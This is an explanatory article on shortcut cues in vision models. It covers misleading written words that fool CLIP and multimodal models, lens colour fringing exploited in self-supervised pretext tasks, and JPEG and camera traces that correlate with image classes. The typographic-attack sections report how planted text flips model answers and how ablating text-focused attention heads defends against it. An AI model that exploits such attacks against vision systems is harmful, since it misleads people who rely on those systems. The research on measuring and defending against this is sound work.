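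The written word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the written word about two times out of three. A SigLIP model, which uses a different contrastive loss, fell less, from 99.2% to 81.4%. Larger notes did more harm, but model size made no clear difference.

The training data made a large difference even when the network design stayed the same. A ViT-B/16 trained on a large pool of image-caption pairs from the web correctly classified 88.7% of the photographs with misleading words, compared with only 71.2% for one trained on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly. This fits the finding that CLIP gives higher scores to pictures with their captions printed on them. A model used to filter training data can therefore pass on its response to text without sharing any parameters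 with the new model. But the filter also changes the data in other ways, so text may not explain the whole gap.

### The attention heads that carry words

Each attention layer in a vision transformer has several heads. Each head mixes information between image patches separately, and the layer then adds the results together. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of these heads carries most of a written word's influence.

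Researchers wrote a wrong class name on each picture in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After every layer of a CLIP model, they trained one simple classifier to predict the object and another to predict the written word, using only the token that collects information for the model's final output. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers. Information about the word was scarce in the first half and rose sharply in the second, until the classifier could identify the word with over 99% accuracy.

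The researchers then measured how much of each head's attention went to patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, gave these patches unusually high attention, and the sharp rise came only after those heads. To test whether they caused the errors, the researchers stopped them from adding anything to the collecting token, which affected at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy on the pictures with wrong names rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by less than one point. When the researchers instead made the heads attend more to the patches, the written word had more influence.

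In the smallest model tested, the attention head with the strongest preference for text also responded strongly to some pictures that the researchers had not altered. Those pictures contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. CLIP therefore processes watermarks with at least some of the same components it uses for misleading notes. A watermark may not change the answer, though, because an agency's name is usually not one of the labels.

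Reading and recognising objects are only partly separate in CLIP. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, broke down the output of each head into many simpler features. Some heads had mostly features for kinds of object, such as Siamese cats. Others had mostly features for writing, including one feature that responded to otherwise unrelated pictures with similar-looking words such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The researchers left the heads in between unassigned. Weakening only the most text-focused heads raised accuracy on misleading pictures by up to 46.9% and lowered it on ordinary ones by at most 1%.

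### Models that answer in sentences

Many multimodal models feed the output of an image encoder into a language model, which answers questions about the picture. A misleading word can cause errors in either part. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several LLaVA models, which all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. On the photographs with misleading notes, LLaVA scored 58.0% with a language model of 13 billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to recognise most of the objects. LLaVA receives the numbers for individual patches, while CLIP compares a single summary of the picture with each label, so some of the information may be easier to find in the patches.

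The strongest model in that test, GPT-4o, fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3% to 91.1%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a preliminary experiment, however, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one less sensitive to text brought no clear improvement.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent open models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.1% correctly, InternVL3.5-14B 53.1% and Gemma3-12B 48.2%. These scores alone don't show how much the text lowered accuracy, because some of the questions may be hard even without it.

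The same study also switched off the text-focused heads in the models' image encoders, which raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points. A similar intervention had raised accuracy by 8 to 36 points in five plain CLIP models, depending on the model and the test. The gain may have been smaller here because the language model still receives the written words through other heads and through the patches. Hufe and colleagues had warned of this limit, because their method protects only the token that summarises the picture.

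These models are good at reading text. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 current models read text in pictures almost perfectly but were poor at recognising its font style.

### Is a word in the picture spurious at all?

A word in a picture often names what the picture shows, so a model that ignored all writing would lose useful evidence. The label on a wine bottle is part of the bottle, and the title on a book cover may be the only way to tell which book it is. In the hand-sorted LAION pairs, the text in the image matched the caption four times as often as it was unrelated.

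A model trained only on pictures without text would also be worse at reading, which people want models to do. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, on 3 million picture-caption pairs, either with text in the pictures or without it. Training with text raised its accuracy on questions that require reading from 13.7% to 19.1%, but lowered it on ordinary questions from 71.2% to 68.9%.

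The argument against relying on words is that a sticky note is not part of the clock beside it. People can read "taxi" on the note and still say that the object is a clock. As with the horse tags, an ideal predictor would give the word little weight when the object is clear. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right on 99.2% of the photographs with the writing covered, so the object was usually clear enough, yet the word still changed most of its answers. The model is therefore wrong to give the word so much weight, though using words is not itself a fault. Web pictures probably do little to correct this in training, because few of them show an object beside the written name of a different one.

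CLIP's answer is still arguably reasonable, because it learned to choose captions, not to name objects. The caption for a photograph of an apple with a note saying "iPod" would probably mention the iPod. A user who offers only the labels "apple" and "iPod" also gives the model no way to describe both. After the 2021 examples appeared, others found that better-worded labels greatly reduced these errors. On this view, the word is good evidence about the caption and becomes a spurious cue only when somebody uses the model to identify the object.

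*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that receives a written instruction together with the picture, so the user can choose whether its output represents the object or the text. In one test, the researchers put a sticker with the wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet pictures, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary models to 48.3%. The new encoder was more accurate on these pictures when instructed to ignore the text, and it could read the sticker when given a different instruction.

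## How does colour fringing from a lens become a training signal?

A camera lens can leave coloured fringes in a photograph because glass bends light of different colours by different amounts. The fringes are often too faint for people to notice, but networks have learned to use them to predict where in a photograph a small patch came from.

### What the lens does to the colours

A lens bends blue light more strongly than red light, which causes two types of chromatic aberration. In longitudinal aberration, the colours come into focus at different distances behind the lens, so one colour is blurrier than the others across the whole picture. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) notes that photographers can reduce this by narrowing the aperture. In lateral aberration, which is the type that reveals position, the colours form images of slightly different sizes,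 so the image in one of the camera's red, green and blue planes is slightly smaller or larger than in the others.

Lens makers often combine two types of glass to align red and blue, but this leaves green slightly misaligned. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) explains that the green plane then tends to be a little smaller than the other two. Red and blue light together look magenta, so the fringes are green on one side of an object and magenta or purple on the other.

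The geometry is simple if positions are measured from the optical centre, which usually lies close to the middle of the picture. If the green plane is smaller by a fraction $s$, a detail at $(x, y)$ in the red and blue planes is at $((1-s)x,\ (1-s)y)$ in the green plane. The green copy is therefore displaced by

$$d = -s\,(x, y), \qquad |d| = s\,r$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre. With a size difference of 0.1%, an edge 2,000 pixels from the centre shifts by 2 pixels, an edge 500 pixels away shifts by half a pixel, and an edge at the centre doesn't shift at all. The shift always points along the radius. Bernacki and Scherer (2026), in *ViT-SpSH*, also model it as proportional to the distance from the centre, with a factor that depends on the lens.

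Suppose a white window frame on a dark wall is in the upper left of a photograph. The green copy of the frame lies slightly towards the lower right, so the frame has a green fringe on that side and a magenta fringe on the upper left, where green is missing. If the frame were in the lower right of the photograph, the two colours would swap. They also swap for a dark frame on a white wall, so a network has to compare the fringe with the brightness on either side of the edge.

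The direction of the shift shows which way the centre lies, and its size shows how far away the centre is. Lenses differ in $s$, so the distance is harder to infer than the direction. The patch must also contain suitable edges. Clear sky has none, and an edge that runs exactly along the radius shows no fringe because the green copy slides along it.

Many expensive lenses and much camera software correct colour fringing almost completely. According to *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation*, software usually does this with a table of shifts calculated for each type of lens, but this is often not feasible. Fringes are still visible in WoodScape, a dataset of fisheye pictures.

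### A task whose label is a position

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained an encoder on ImageNet pictures without using their labels. In their pretext task, context prediction, a program cuts one patch from a picture and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it. The network receives both patches and has to predict the second one's position. The correct answer is available without labels because the program chose the position.

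The researchers expected this task to teach the network about objects, because a patch of a cat's ear is easier to place relative to a patch of the cat's face if the network recognises both as parts of a cat. They left a 48-pixel gap between the 96-pixel-wide patches and randomly moved each patch by up to 7 pixels to stop the network from just following lines from one patch into the next.

Researchers noticed the fault when they used the trained network to find patches similar to a given one. Many matches made sense, such as other car wheels for a car wheel. But the network matched some patches to others from the same position in different pictures, regardless of content, because their colour fringes were similar. A network that can use fringes to locate two patches relative to the lens can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

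To test this directly, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of pictures where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre of the picture. Removing colour differences between green and magenta raised the network's error to 0.321, eliminating a little over half of its advantage over guessing the centre.

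These pictures are a favourable selection, and the remaining advantage could come from other clues to position, such as sky near the top. The rise in error is better evidence for fringes than the low error itself, because the treatment changes very little in the picture except green and magenta. The researchers had also shrunk the pictures to at most 450,000 pixels for context prediction. At that size, a difference of 0.1% moves an edge in the corner by only about half a pixel, but that is still enough to change the green value of a pixel on a black-and-white edge by half its range.

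Doersch and colleagues tried two treatments on the training patches. The first, projection, removes the part of each pixel's colour that lies along the green–magenta axis $a = [-1, 2, -1]$:

$$B = I - \frac{a^{T}a}{aa^{T}} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -1\\ 2 & 2 & 2\\ -1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a pixel's red, green and blue values by $B$ turns a greenish pixel of (100, 160, 100) into a grey one of (120, 120, 120). This preserves differences between red and blue, so the method relies on the lens having aligned those two colours.

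The second treatment, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour plane in each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. With only one plane left, the network can't compare the positions of different colours.

Training encoders on context prediction with either treatment improved object detection on PASCAL VOC 2007. Mean average precision rose from 39.8 without such training to 45.7 with projection and 46.3 with colour dropping. The comparison doesn't include an encoder trained on untreated patches, so it doesn't show how much harm the fringes would have done.

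The same problem can affect other tasks that use positions as labels. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) cut pictures into nine tiles, shuffled them and trained a network to identify how they had been shuffled. If fringes reveal where each tile came from, the network can solve the puzzle one tile at a time. To prevent this, Noroozi and Favaro randomly shifted the colour planes against each other and also used greyscale pictures.

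### Chroma blur and the price of losing colour

Removing colour also removes information about objects. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, tested this on photographs of bird species, which often differ in colour pattern, and of car models. They also proposed a gentler treatment called chroma blurring, which separates each picture into brightness and colour, averages the colour over squares of 13 by 13 pixels, and leaves the brightness sharp. This blends a fringe a pixel or two wide into its surroundings but keeps a red patch on a wing red. On a goldfish with a green fringe around its head, the blur replaced the green with the fish's red. However, small, strongly coloured areas can lose some of their colour or bleed into their neighbours.

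The researchers trained encoders on ImageNet patches with each treatment, then trained them further to classify the birds and cars. They did this with both a simple version of context prediction and one that included most of their other improvements, such as extra patch arrangements and rotated pictures.

| Version of the task | Colour treatment | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
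| Simple | None | 65.04% | 80.21% |
| Simple | Colour dropping | 62.36% | 79.70% |
| Simple | Chroma blur | 65.17% | 80.95% |
| Improved | None | 68.23% | 83.70% |
| Improved | Colour dropping | 65.73% | 82.94% |
| Improved | Chroma blur | 68.42% | 83.58% |

Colour dropping lowered accuracy on birds by about 2.5 points in both versions, whereas chroma blur didn't lower it. Colour dropping didn't help with cars either, which Mundhenk and colleagues call perplexing. If the fringes had seriously damaged the encoder, removing them should have clearly improved accuracy, but chroma blur raised the average of the two accuracies by only 0.44 points in the simple version and 0.04 in the improved one. Networks can evidently learn from fringes and still learn a lot about objects.

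Mundhenk and colleagues suspect that rotation explains why chroma blur stopped helping. In the improved version, the network had to identify the picture's orientation as well as the arrangement of the patches. Fringes point along the radius whichever way up the picture is, so the network can't use them to tell an upright picture from an upside-down one. A network that relied on fringes alone would be wrong half the time with two orientations and three quarters of the time with four. Some of the improved network's first-layer filters still responded to fringes unless the colour in its training pictures was blurred.

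### A network that removes easy cues

Researchers found the fringes by chance and then designed treatments by hand. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated the search with a second network, which they call a lens although it has nothing to do with glass. It alters each picture slightly before the encoder receives it. The encoder learns to solve the pretext task, while the lens network learns to make the task harder without changing the picture much. In one version, its loss is

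$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - L(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $L(x_i)$ is the altered copy of picture $x_i$. A large $\lambda$ permits only small changes, so the lens network has to target whatever gives the answer away most cheaply.

The researchers first tested the lens network on an artificial version of chromatic aberration. They trained an encoder to predict whether a CIFAR-10 picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and shifted the colour planes in a direction that revealed the turn. They then trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to recognise ten kinds of object. It scored 19.3% without the lens network and 73.5% with it, compared with 81.8% when the pictures contained no added shift. An encoder can therefore learn very little about objects if it can solve its task using colour shifts. The effect is much larger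 than in the bird and car tests, but the artificial cue was in every picture and directly indicated the turn, whereas real fringes vary from lens to lens.

The lens network changed ImageNet images differently depending on the task. For predicting the relative position of patches, it mostly altered coloured fringes along high-contrast edges. For jigsaw puzzles, it made broader colour changes towards the borders of the picture, which suggests that the encoder had been matching colours between tiles. For rotation, it concealed watermarks, logos, and the heads and feet of animals. Printed text is normally upright, so a logo in the corner shows how far the picture has been turned. A lens network trained on YouTube frames, which often contain credits, responded more strongly to overlaid text than one trained on ImageNet.

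The lens network alters whatever makes the task easy, including core features such as heads and feet as well as artefacts. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined the encoder's outputs for the altered and unaltered pictures. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 40.2% to 42.1% for encoders trained on relative position and from 46.6% to 48.6% for those trained on rotation. The gains can't be attributed to removing fringes or watermarks alone, because the lens network altered many other features.

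### Finding where a photograph has been cropped

Fringes can also reveal that a photograph has been cropped. In an uncropped photograph, they grow from the middle towards the edges. If somebody keeps only the upper left quarter, the fringes fade towards its lower right corner, where the optical centre now lies. Van Hoorick and Vondrick, in *Dissecting Image Crops*, trained a network to detect such signs of cropping in about 700,000 photographs from Flickr. They kept the pictures up to 2,048 pixels wide, because shrinking them further would have destroyed much of the fine detail.

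One part of their model predicts which cell of a four-by-four grid a patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. It did best on patches with many edges and visible fringes, and worst on smooth or blurry ones. To test whether the fringes mattered, the researchers shrank the green plane of the test photographs a little further. The network then located patches considerably better, and did so again when they enlarged the red or blue plane. This is strong causal evidence that the network uses the fringes, because the objects in the photographs stayed the same.

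The network also used signals other than fringes. Its accuracy fell from 21% to 15% on greyscale copies of the test photographs, so about nine of the 15 points above chance remained. Some of the remainder may come from lenses darkening the corners, and some from photographers' habits, such as keeping the sky at the top. Greyscale also doesn't completely remove chromatic aberration, since merging displaced colour planes leaves a slightly smeared edge.

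The full model combines 16 patches with a small copy of the whole picture. Its accuracy at judging whether a photograph had been cropped was 86%, compared with an average of 67% for 16 people on a sample of 100 photographs. In greyscale, the model's accuracy fell to 81%. The accuracy of a version that received only the small copy, in which fringes are probably too fine to detect, fell only from 79% to 78%. Colour therefore mattered mainly when the network had the patches, as one would expect if it was using fringes.

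### Could fringes predict an object?

The patch experiments show that networks can use fringes to predict position, but not that a classifier uses them to recognise a horse or a car. Optics links fringes to position in every photograph taken with an imperfect lens, but not to the type of object photographed.

For colour fringes to predict a class, its photographs would have to come from different lenses than those of other classes, or from a different part of the frame. The lenses could differ if amateurs with cheap cameras photographed one species and professionals with well-corrected lenses photographed another. The part of the frame could differ if a developer cut objects out of larger pictures. In pictures from a car's fisheye camera, for example, pedestrians might be near the edges more often than vehicles are. The fringes on a cut-out object could then indicate its original position,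 which would help predict its class.

The fringes would also have to remain detectable after resizing. In a picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a 0.1% size difference shifts an edge in the corner by about 0.16 pixels, and cropping to the centre beforehand reduces this further. A network might still detect such a small shift by combining many edges, but it would be a weak cue compared with a clearly visible animal.

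Networks can learn to recognise fringed photographs. Bernacki and Scherer trained a vision transformer, with added maps of the differences between colour planes, to separate photographs with evident fringes from those without. Its precision and recall were 0.96 to 0.97, compared with about 0.73 for a simple convolutional network. The collection had only around 800 photographs, and some of the success could come from their content if fringed photographs more often show subjects such as branches against a bright sky.

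Ordinary class labels may encourage networks to use fringes less than position labels do. In *Dissecting Image Crops*, the patch network's first-layer filters are clearly more sensitive to changes between green and magenta than those of an ImageNet classifier. However, the two networks were trained on different pictures at different resolutions, so the labels may not be the only reason.

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing this directly. The task was to distinguish two manufacturers' shampoo bottles by tiny differences in the printed batch codes. When each manufacturer's bottles had been photographed with different phones, a ResNet-34 learned to recognise the phones instead. On test pictures where phone and manufacturer were unrelated, it scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, compared with 97.4% after training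 on balanced pictures.

A camera can thus become a spurious cue for an object's class, but the networks probably didn't identify the phones by their fringes. They recognised the phones from squares of just 32 by 32 pixels, often including featureless areas of plastic where fringes can't appear. They also recognised them in greyscale, though this is weaker evidence because fringing still smears edges in greyscale. Jackson and colleagues think the phones' built-in image processing is a more likely source of the signal. Their pictures were close crops from roughly the same part of each frame, so if that part was near the centre, there would have been little fringing for the networks to learn from.

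## Do camera settings, compression and colour casts predict what a photograph shows?

In the shampoo test, the networks probably recognised the phones by their image processing. Every digital photograph goes through some such processing. It can become a spurious cue only if photographs of different subjects tend to be processed differently and the traces survive in the pixels the network receives.

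### What the camera and the file format leave in the pixels

JPEG saves space by storing a photograph approximately. The software converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the weight of each pattern by a step size and keeps the nearest whole number. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 becomes 4, which turns back into 40 when somebody opens the file.

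The list of steps is called the quantisation table, and the JPEG quality setting scales it. In common software the steps at quality 75 are about five times as large as at quality 95, so the weights of more fine patterns round to zero. Rounding leaves slight jumps between neighbouring blocks and makes the weights cluster at multiples of the step.

Chroma subsampling discards colour detail before this rounding. The setting 4:4:4 keeps both colour values for every pixel, while 4:2:0 keeps one pair for each square of four pixels, so four pixels take six numbers instead of twelve. People rarely notice, but the red of a flower may bleed a pixel or so into the leaf behind it. Unlike lens fringes, this bleeding doesn't depend on the flower's position in the frame.

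White balance is the camera's correction for the colour of the light. Under an incandescent bulb, a sensor might record white paper as an orange (200, 160, 80). Multiplying red by 0.8 and blue by 2 gives a neutral (160, 160, 160). If the camera estimates the light wrongly, it applies the wrong factors and the whole picture gets a colour cast. Afifi and Brown (2019) explain in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that cameras then apply further, nonlinear changes to colour and contrast, so rescaling red, green and blue afterwards doesn't properly undo the mistake.

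Other settings leave traces in the image too. A high ISO speed, used in dim light, amplifies the sensor's noise along with its signal. A wide aperture blurs the background, and sharpening software adds thin light and dark rims along edges. Cameras usually write their settings into the file as Exif tags, but a classifier receives only the pixels.

### Predicting the settings from an encoder's output

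*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the outputs of 47 pretrained encoders retain these traces. Of the encoders, 24 had been trained on images with captions, 11 on images with ImageNet labels, and 12 on images alone. The researchers recompressed each ImageNet image with one of six randomly chosen JPEG settings, which combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with 4:2:0 or 4:4:4 chroma subsampling. Without changing the encoders' parameters, they then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from each encoder's output.

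Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, while predictions from the best caption-trained encoders were more than 80% accurate. Their accuracy also exceeded 80% for three degrees of sharpening and three of resizing. Encoders trained on pictures alone generally gave the lowest accuracy. The interpolation method, the formula that fills in pixels during resizing, was the hardest property to predict, but the best encoders still performed well above chance.

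Camera settings are harder to test because nobody can change them after taking a photograph. The researchers therefore collected 356,459 photographs with Exif tags from Flickr, taking at most ten per photographer per month and using different photographers for the training and test sets. A classifier could still predict the focal length from the content, for example by recognising birds if people photograph them at long focal lengths. To prevent this, they masked the central 95% of every picture, which left only a thin frame and made the ImageNet classes practically unrecognisable.

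The encoders' output predicted camera settings better than chance even from this frame. Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11.1% of the time, but every caption-trained encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. The mask leaves some clues to the scene, since a dark border suggests a night photograph and therefore a high ISO speed. Brightness is a less obvious clue to the manufacturer.

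Accuracy was higher without the mask, possibly because more pixels contain more of the camera's trace. Ramos and colleagues also see the difference as a sign that camera settings correlate with a photograph's subject.

### When compression agrees with the wrong class

An encoder can record how a picture was compressed without harming a classifier that uses its output, as long as the classifier gives that information little weight. To measure the harm, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training pictures with encoder outputs most similar to the test picture's and predicts a label from theirs. They then varied how the training pictures were processed relative to each test picture.

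| Training pictures of the correct class | Training pictures of other classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test picture | Same processing | Baseline |
| Same | Different | Higher in sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same | Lower in sensitive encoders |
| Random | Random | Typically slightly below baseline |

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Caption-trained encoders were the most affected, and those trained on pictures alone the least. The last row shows that a mixture of settings does little damage by itself. Large errors appeared when the processing correlated with the classes. The two middle rows are extreme cases, because the researchers had to prepare a separate training set for every test picture. Processing and class would rarely correlate so closely in an ordinary dataset.

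To test the effect of cameras, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when all the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the correct match. When the others came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, the success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85%. The shared camera type led it to choose photographs of different subjects, although the two photographs in each pair show practically the same thing.

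Ramos and colleagues suspected that caption-trained encoders are so sensitive to traces of processing and the camera because their training uses little augmentation, whereas encoders trained on pictures alone are usually trained on heavily recoloured and blurred copies. The researchers trained a CLIP-type model with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced the traces of processing and, less consistently, those of the camera. But SigLIP models also contain less information about JPEG settings than other caption-trained models, even though their training doesn't use heavy augmentation. Missing augmentation would also explain only why a network fails to discard the traces, not why training made them useful.

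### How strongly do settings and subjects go together?

Largely the same team looked for that reason in the training data. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured the association between class and JPEG setting by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible one:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

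Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of pictures of class $i$ with setting $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. There are $n$ pictures, $r$ classes and $c$ settings. Suppose 60 of 100 horse pictures and 40 of 100 car pictures have quality 95, and the rest have quality 75. Each expected count is 50, so $\chi^2 = 4 \times 10^2/50 = 8$ and $V = \sqrt{8/200} = 0.2$.

V is 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 for the full version, which has about 21,000 classes. In the example with horses and cars, these values would correspond to splits of about 52 to 48 and 53 to 47. Both associations are weak, and part of each may be noise, because in a finite dataset the formula gives a value above zero even when class and setting are unrelated. That value is about 0.028 for 1,000 classes and 1.3 million pictures, and about 0.039 for 21,000 classes and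 14 million pictures. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the true associations are weaker than reported, although the full ImageNet still has the stronger one.

Networks trained on the full ImageNet were also more sensitive to compression and camera traces than networks of the same design trained on 1,000 classes. This fits the idea that networks become sensitive to these traces because the traces are associated with what the photographs show, but the two datasets differ in other ways. For instance, telling 21,000 classes apart may require finer detail, and a network that preserves fine detail will preserve compression traces too.

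Camera settings seem to depend on the subject more clearly than JPEG settings do. About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned-up release of the LAION web collection, still have their Exif tags. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these pictures into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, as one would expect, since photographers stand at the side of the pitch. Photographs of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and those of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. In a random sample of 6.4 million of these pictures, V was 0.255. That figure isn't comparable with the ones for ImageNet, because it covers combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed instead of JPEG settings.

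### Tying compression to the class

Stojnić and colleagues tested the cause directly by creating the association themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining eleven quality levels from 75 to 95 with 4:2:0 or 4:4:4 chroma subsampling, and randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. Here V is roughly equal to $p$, so the natural value of 0.047 is about what would result from tying one picture in twenty to its class's setting.

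The setting can't identify a class by itself. With 22 settings for 1,000 classes, about 45 classes share each setting, so a network using only the setting would be right 2.2% of the time at best, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the setting rules out most of the other classes, which helps when two dog breeds look alike but have different settings.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 at each of seven values of $p$ and tested it on two sets of pictures. On a test set with the same link between class and compression as the training pictures, accuracy rose as the link became stronger. On the original ImageNet test set, accuracy stayed about the same while the link was weak, then fell more and more as the link became stronger.

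The JPEG setting could also be predicted more accurately from the encoder's output as $p$ rose. Since the mixture of settings was about the same at every value of $p$ and only their link to the classes changed, this is strong evidence that the link caused the sensitivity. Two vision transformers showed the same pattern.

It is less clear how much of the sensitivity in ordinary networks comes from ImageNet's natural association. At $p = 0$, the accuracy of predicting JPEG settings was close to chance and lower than for a network trained on the original pictures. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this difference to the natural association. However, recompressing every picture at random is also a form of augmentation, and the network may learn to disregard JPEG settings because it is trained on many that are unrelated to the class. Accuracy on ordinary pictures clearly fell only when the link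 between settings and class was much stronger than the one in ImageNet.

In another experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They saved all the pictures with the same high-quality JPEG setting, so the setting could not indicate the class. The networks' output still predicted JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. They suggest that the generator reproduces the compression traces in its own training pictures, including their link to what a picture shows. Networks may also retain some fine detail whether or not it predicts anything, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

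### Traces that nobody tied to a label

Training on class-linked compression also made the networks more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not linked to the classes. As $p$ rose, the networks' output better predicted how a picture had been resized, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture. When the researchers linked classes to 13 degrees of resizing instead of JPEG settings, sensitivity again grew as the link strengthened. Networks trained this way seem to develop a general response to low-level detail, which would explain how a weak association with one setting could make them sensitive to several others.

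The researchers trained a classifier to predict the settings from the output of each of the ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. The first two blocks were enough for good accuracy, and the third improved it, whether or not the researchers had strongly linked compression to image class. In the deeper layers, information about the settings declined in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept growing in the one trained with the link. Early filters respond to fine detail in any case, so the link seems mainly to determine whether later layers discard the information about settings. Traces of resizing also remained in the deeper layers of the network trained on linked compression.

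Camera settings and topics were already linked in the LAION pictures, so Stojnić and colleagues could test the effect of this link without artificial recompression. They selected two further subsets of 6.4 million pictures. To strengthen the link in one, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings, which raised V from 0.255 to 0.396. To weaken it in the other, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. They trained CLIP-type models on all three sets.

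The camera consistently interfered more with scene matching in models trained on the stronger set, and these models were the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. Models trained on the weaker set were the best at recognising classes and tended to be the least affected by the camera. The photographers chose the camera settings in this experiment, but the researchers selected the pictures to exaggerate or weaken the link, which may also have changed the variety of pictures within each topic. The results for predicting the settings from the output were inconclusive, so the evidence comes mainly from the scene-matching tests.

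### Blur, colour changes and greyscale

If a network relies on fine detail and exact colour, altering both at random during training should weaken that reliance. Training a ResNet-50 with added blur noticeably reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes (colour jitter) and conversion to greyscale reduced both.

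Stojnić and colleagues also tried a remedy for encoders that were already trained. They added a linear layer after the frozen encoder and alternated between two training steps. In one, a classifier learned to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. In the other, the layer learned to make that prediction fail while keeping its output close to the original. The table shows both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. "Distraction" is the difference in percentage points between the favourable set-up, for example where pictures of the correct class share the test picture's compression, and the unfavourable one, where the other pictures share it.

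| | Guessing | No remedy | Augmentation | Extra layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting predicted | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing predicted | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer predicted | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
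| Distraction by camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Even without a remedy, this network scored only 2.7 points lower under the least favourable arrangement of compression than under the most favourable one. An ordinary ImageNet classifier is therefore naturally sensitive to compression, but only slightly, and considerably less so than many caption-trained encoders.

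The extra layer was trained only against JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. This fits the idea of a general response to low-level detail. In their watermark research, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen another.

Training with both augmentations lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.7 points. Part of this loss could come from removing a cue that helps on ImageNet's own test pictures, which probably share the natural link between camera traces and classes, but blur and greyscale also remove useful detail from the object. The augmentations raised accuracy on pictures unlike the training set, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which has paintings, toys and other renditions of the classes, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on a set of sketches. The gain on sketches is weak evidence about camera traces, because training on greyscale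 pictures should make black-and-white drawings easier to classify anyway.

### Detectors that learned compression instead

Compression can be an almost perfect cue when the two classes come from different sources, as happened in datasets for training detectors of AI-generated pictures. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a large dataset whose real pictures are JPEGs from ImageNet, mostly of quality 96. The generated pictures are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. A detector can therefore classify nearly every picture correctly from signs of JPEG compression.

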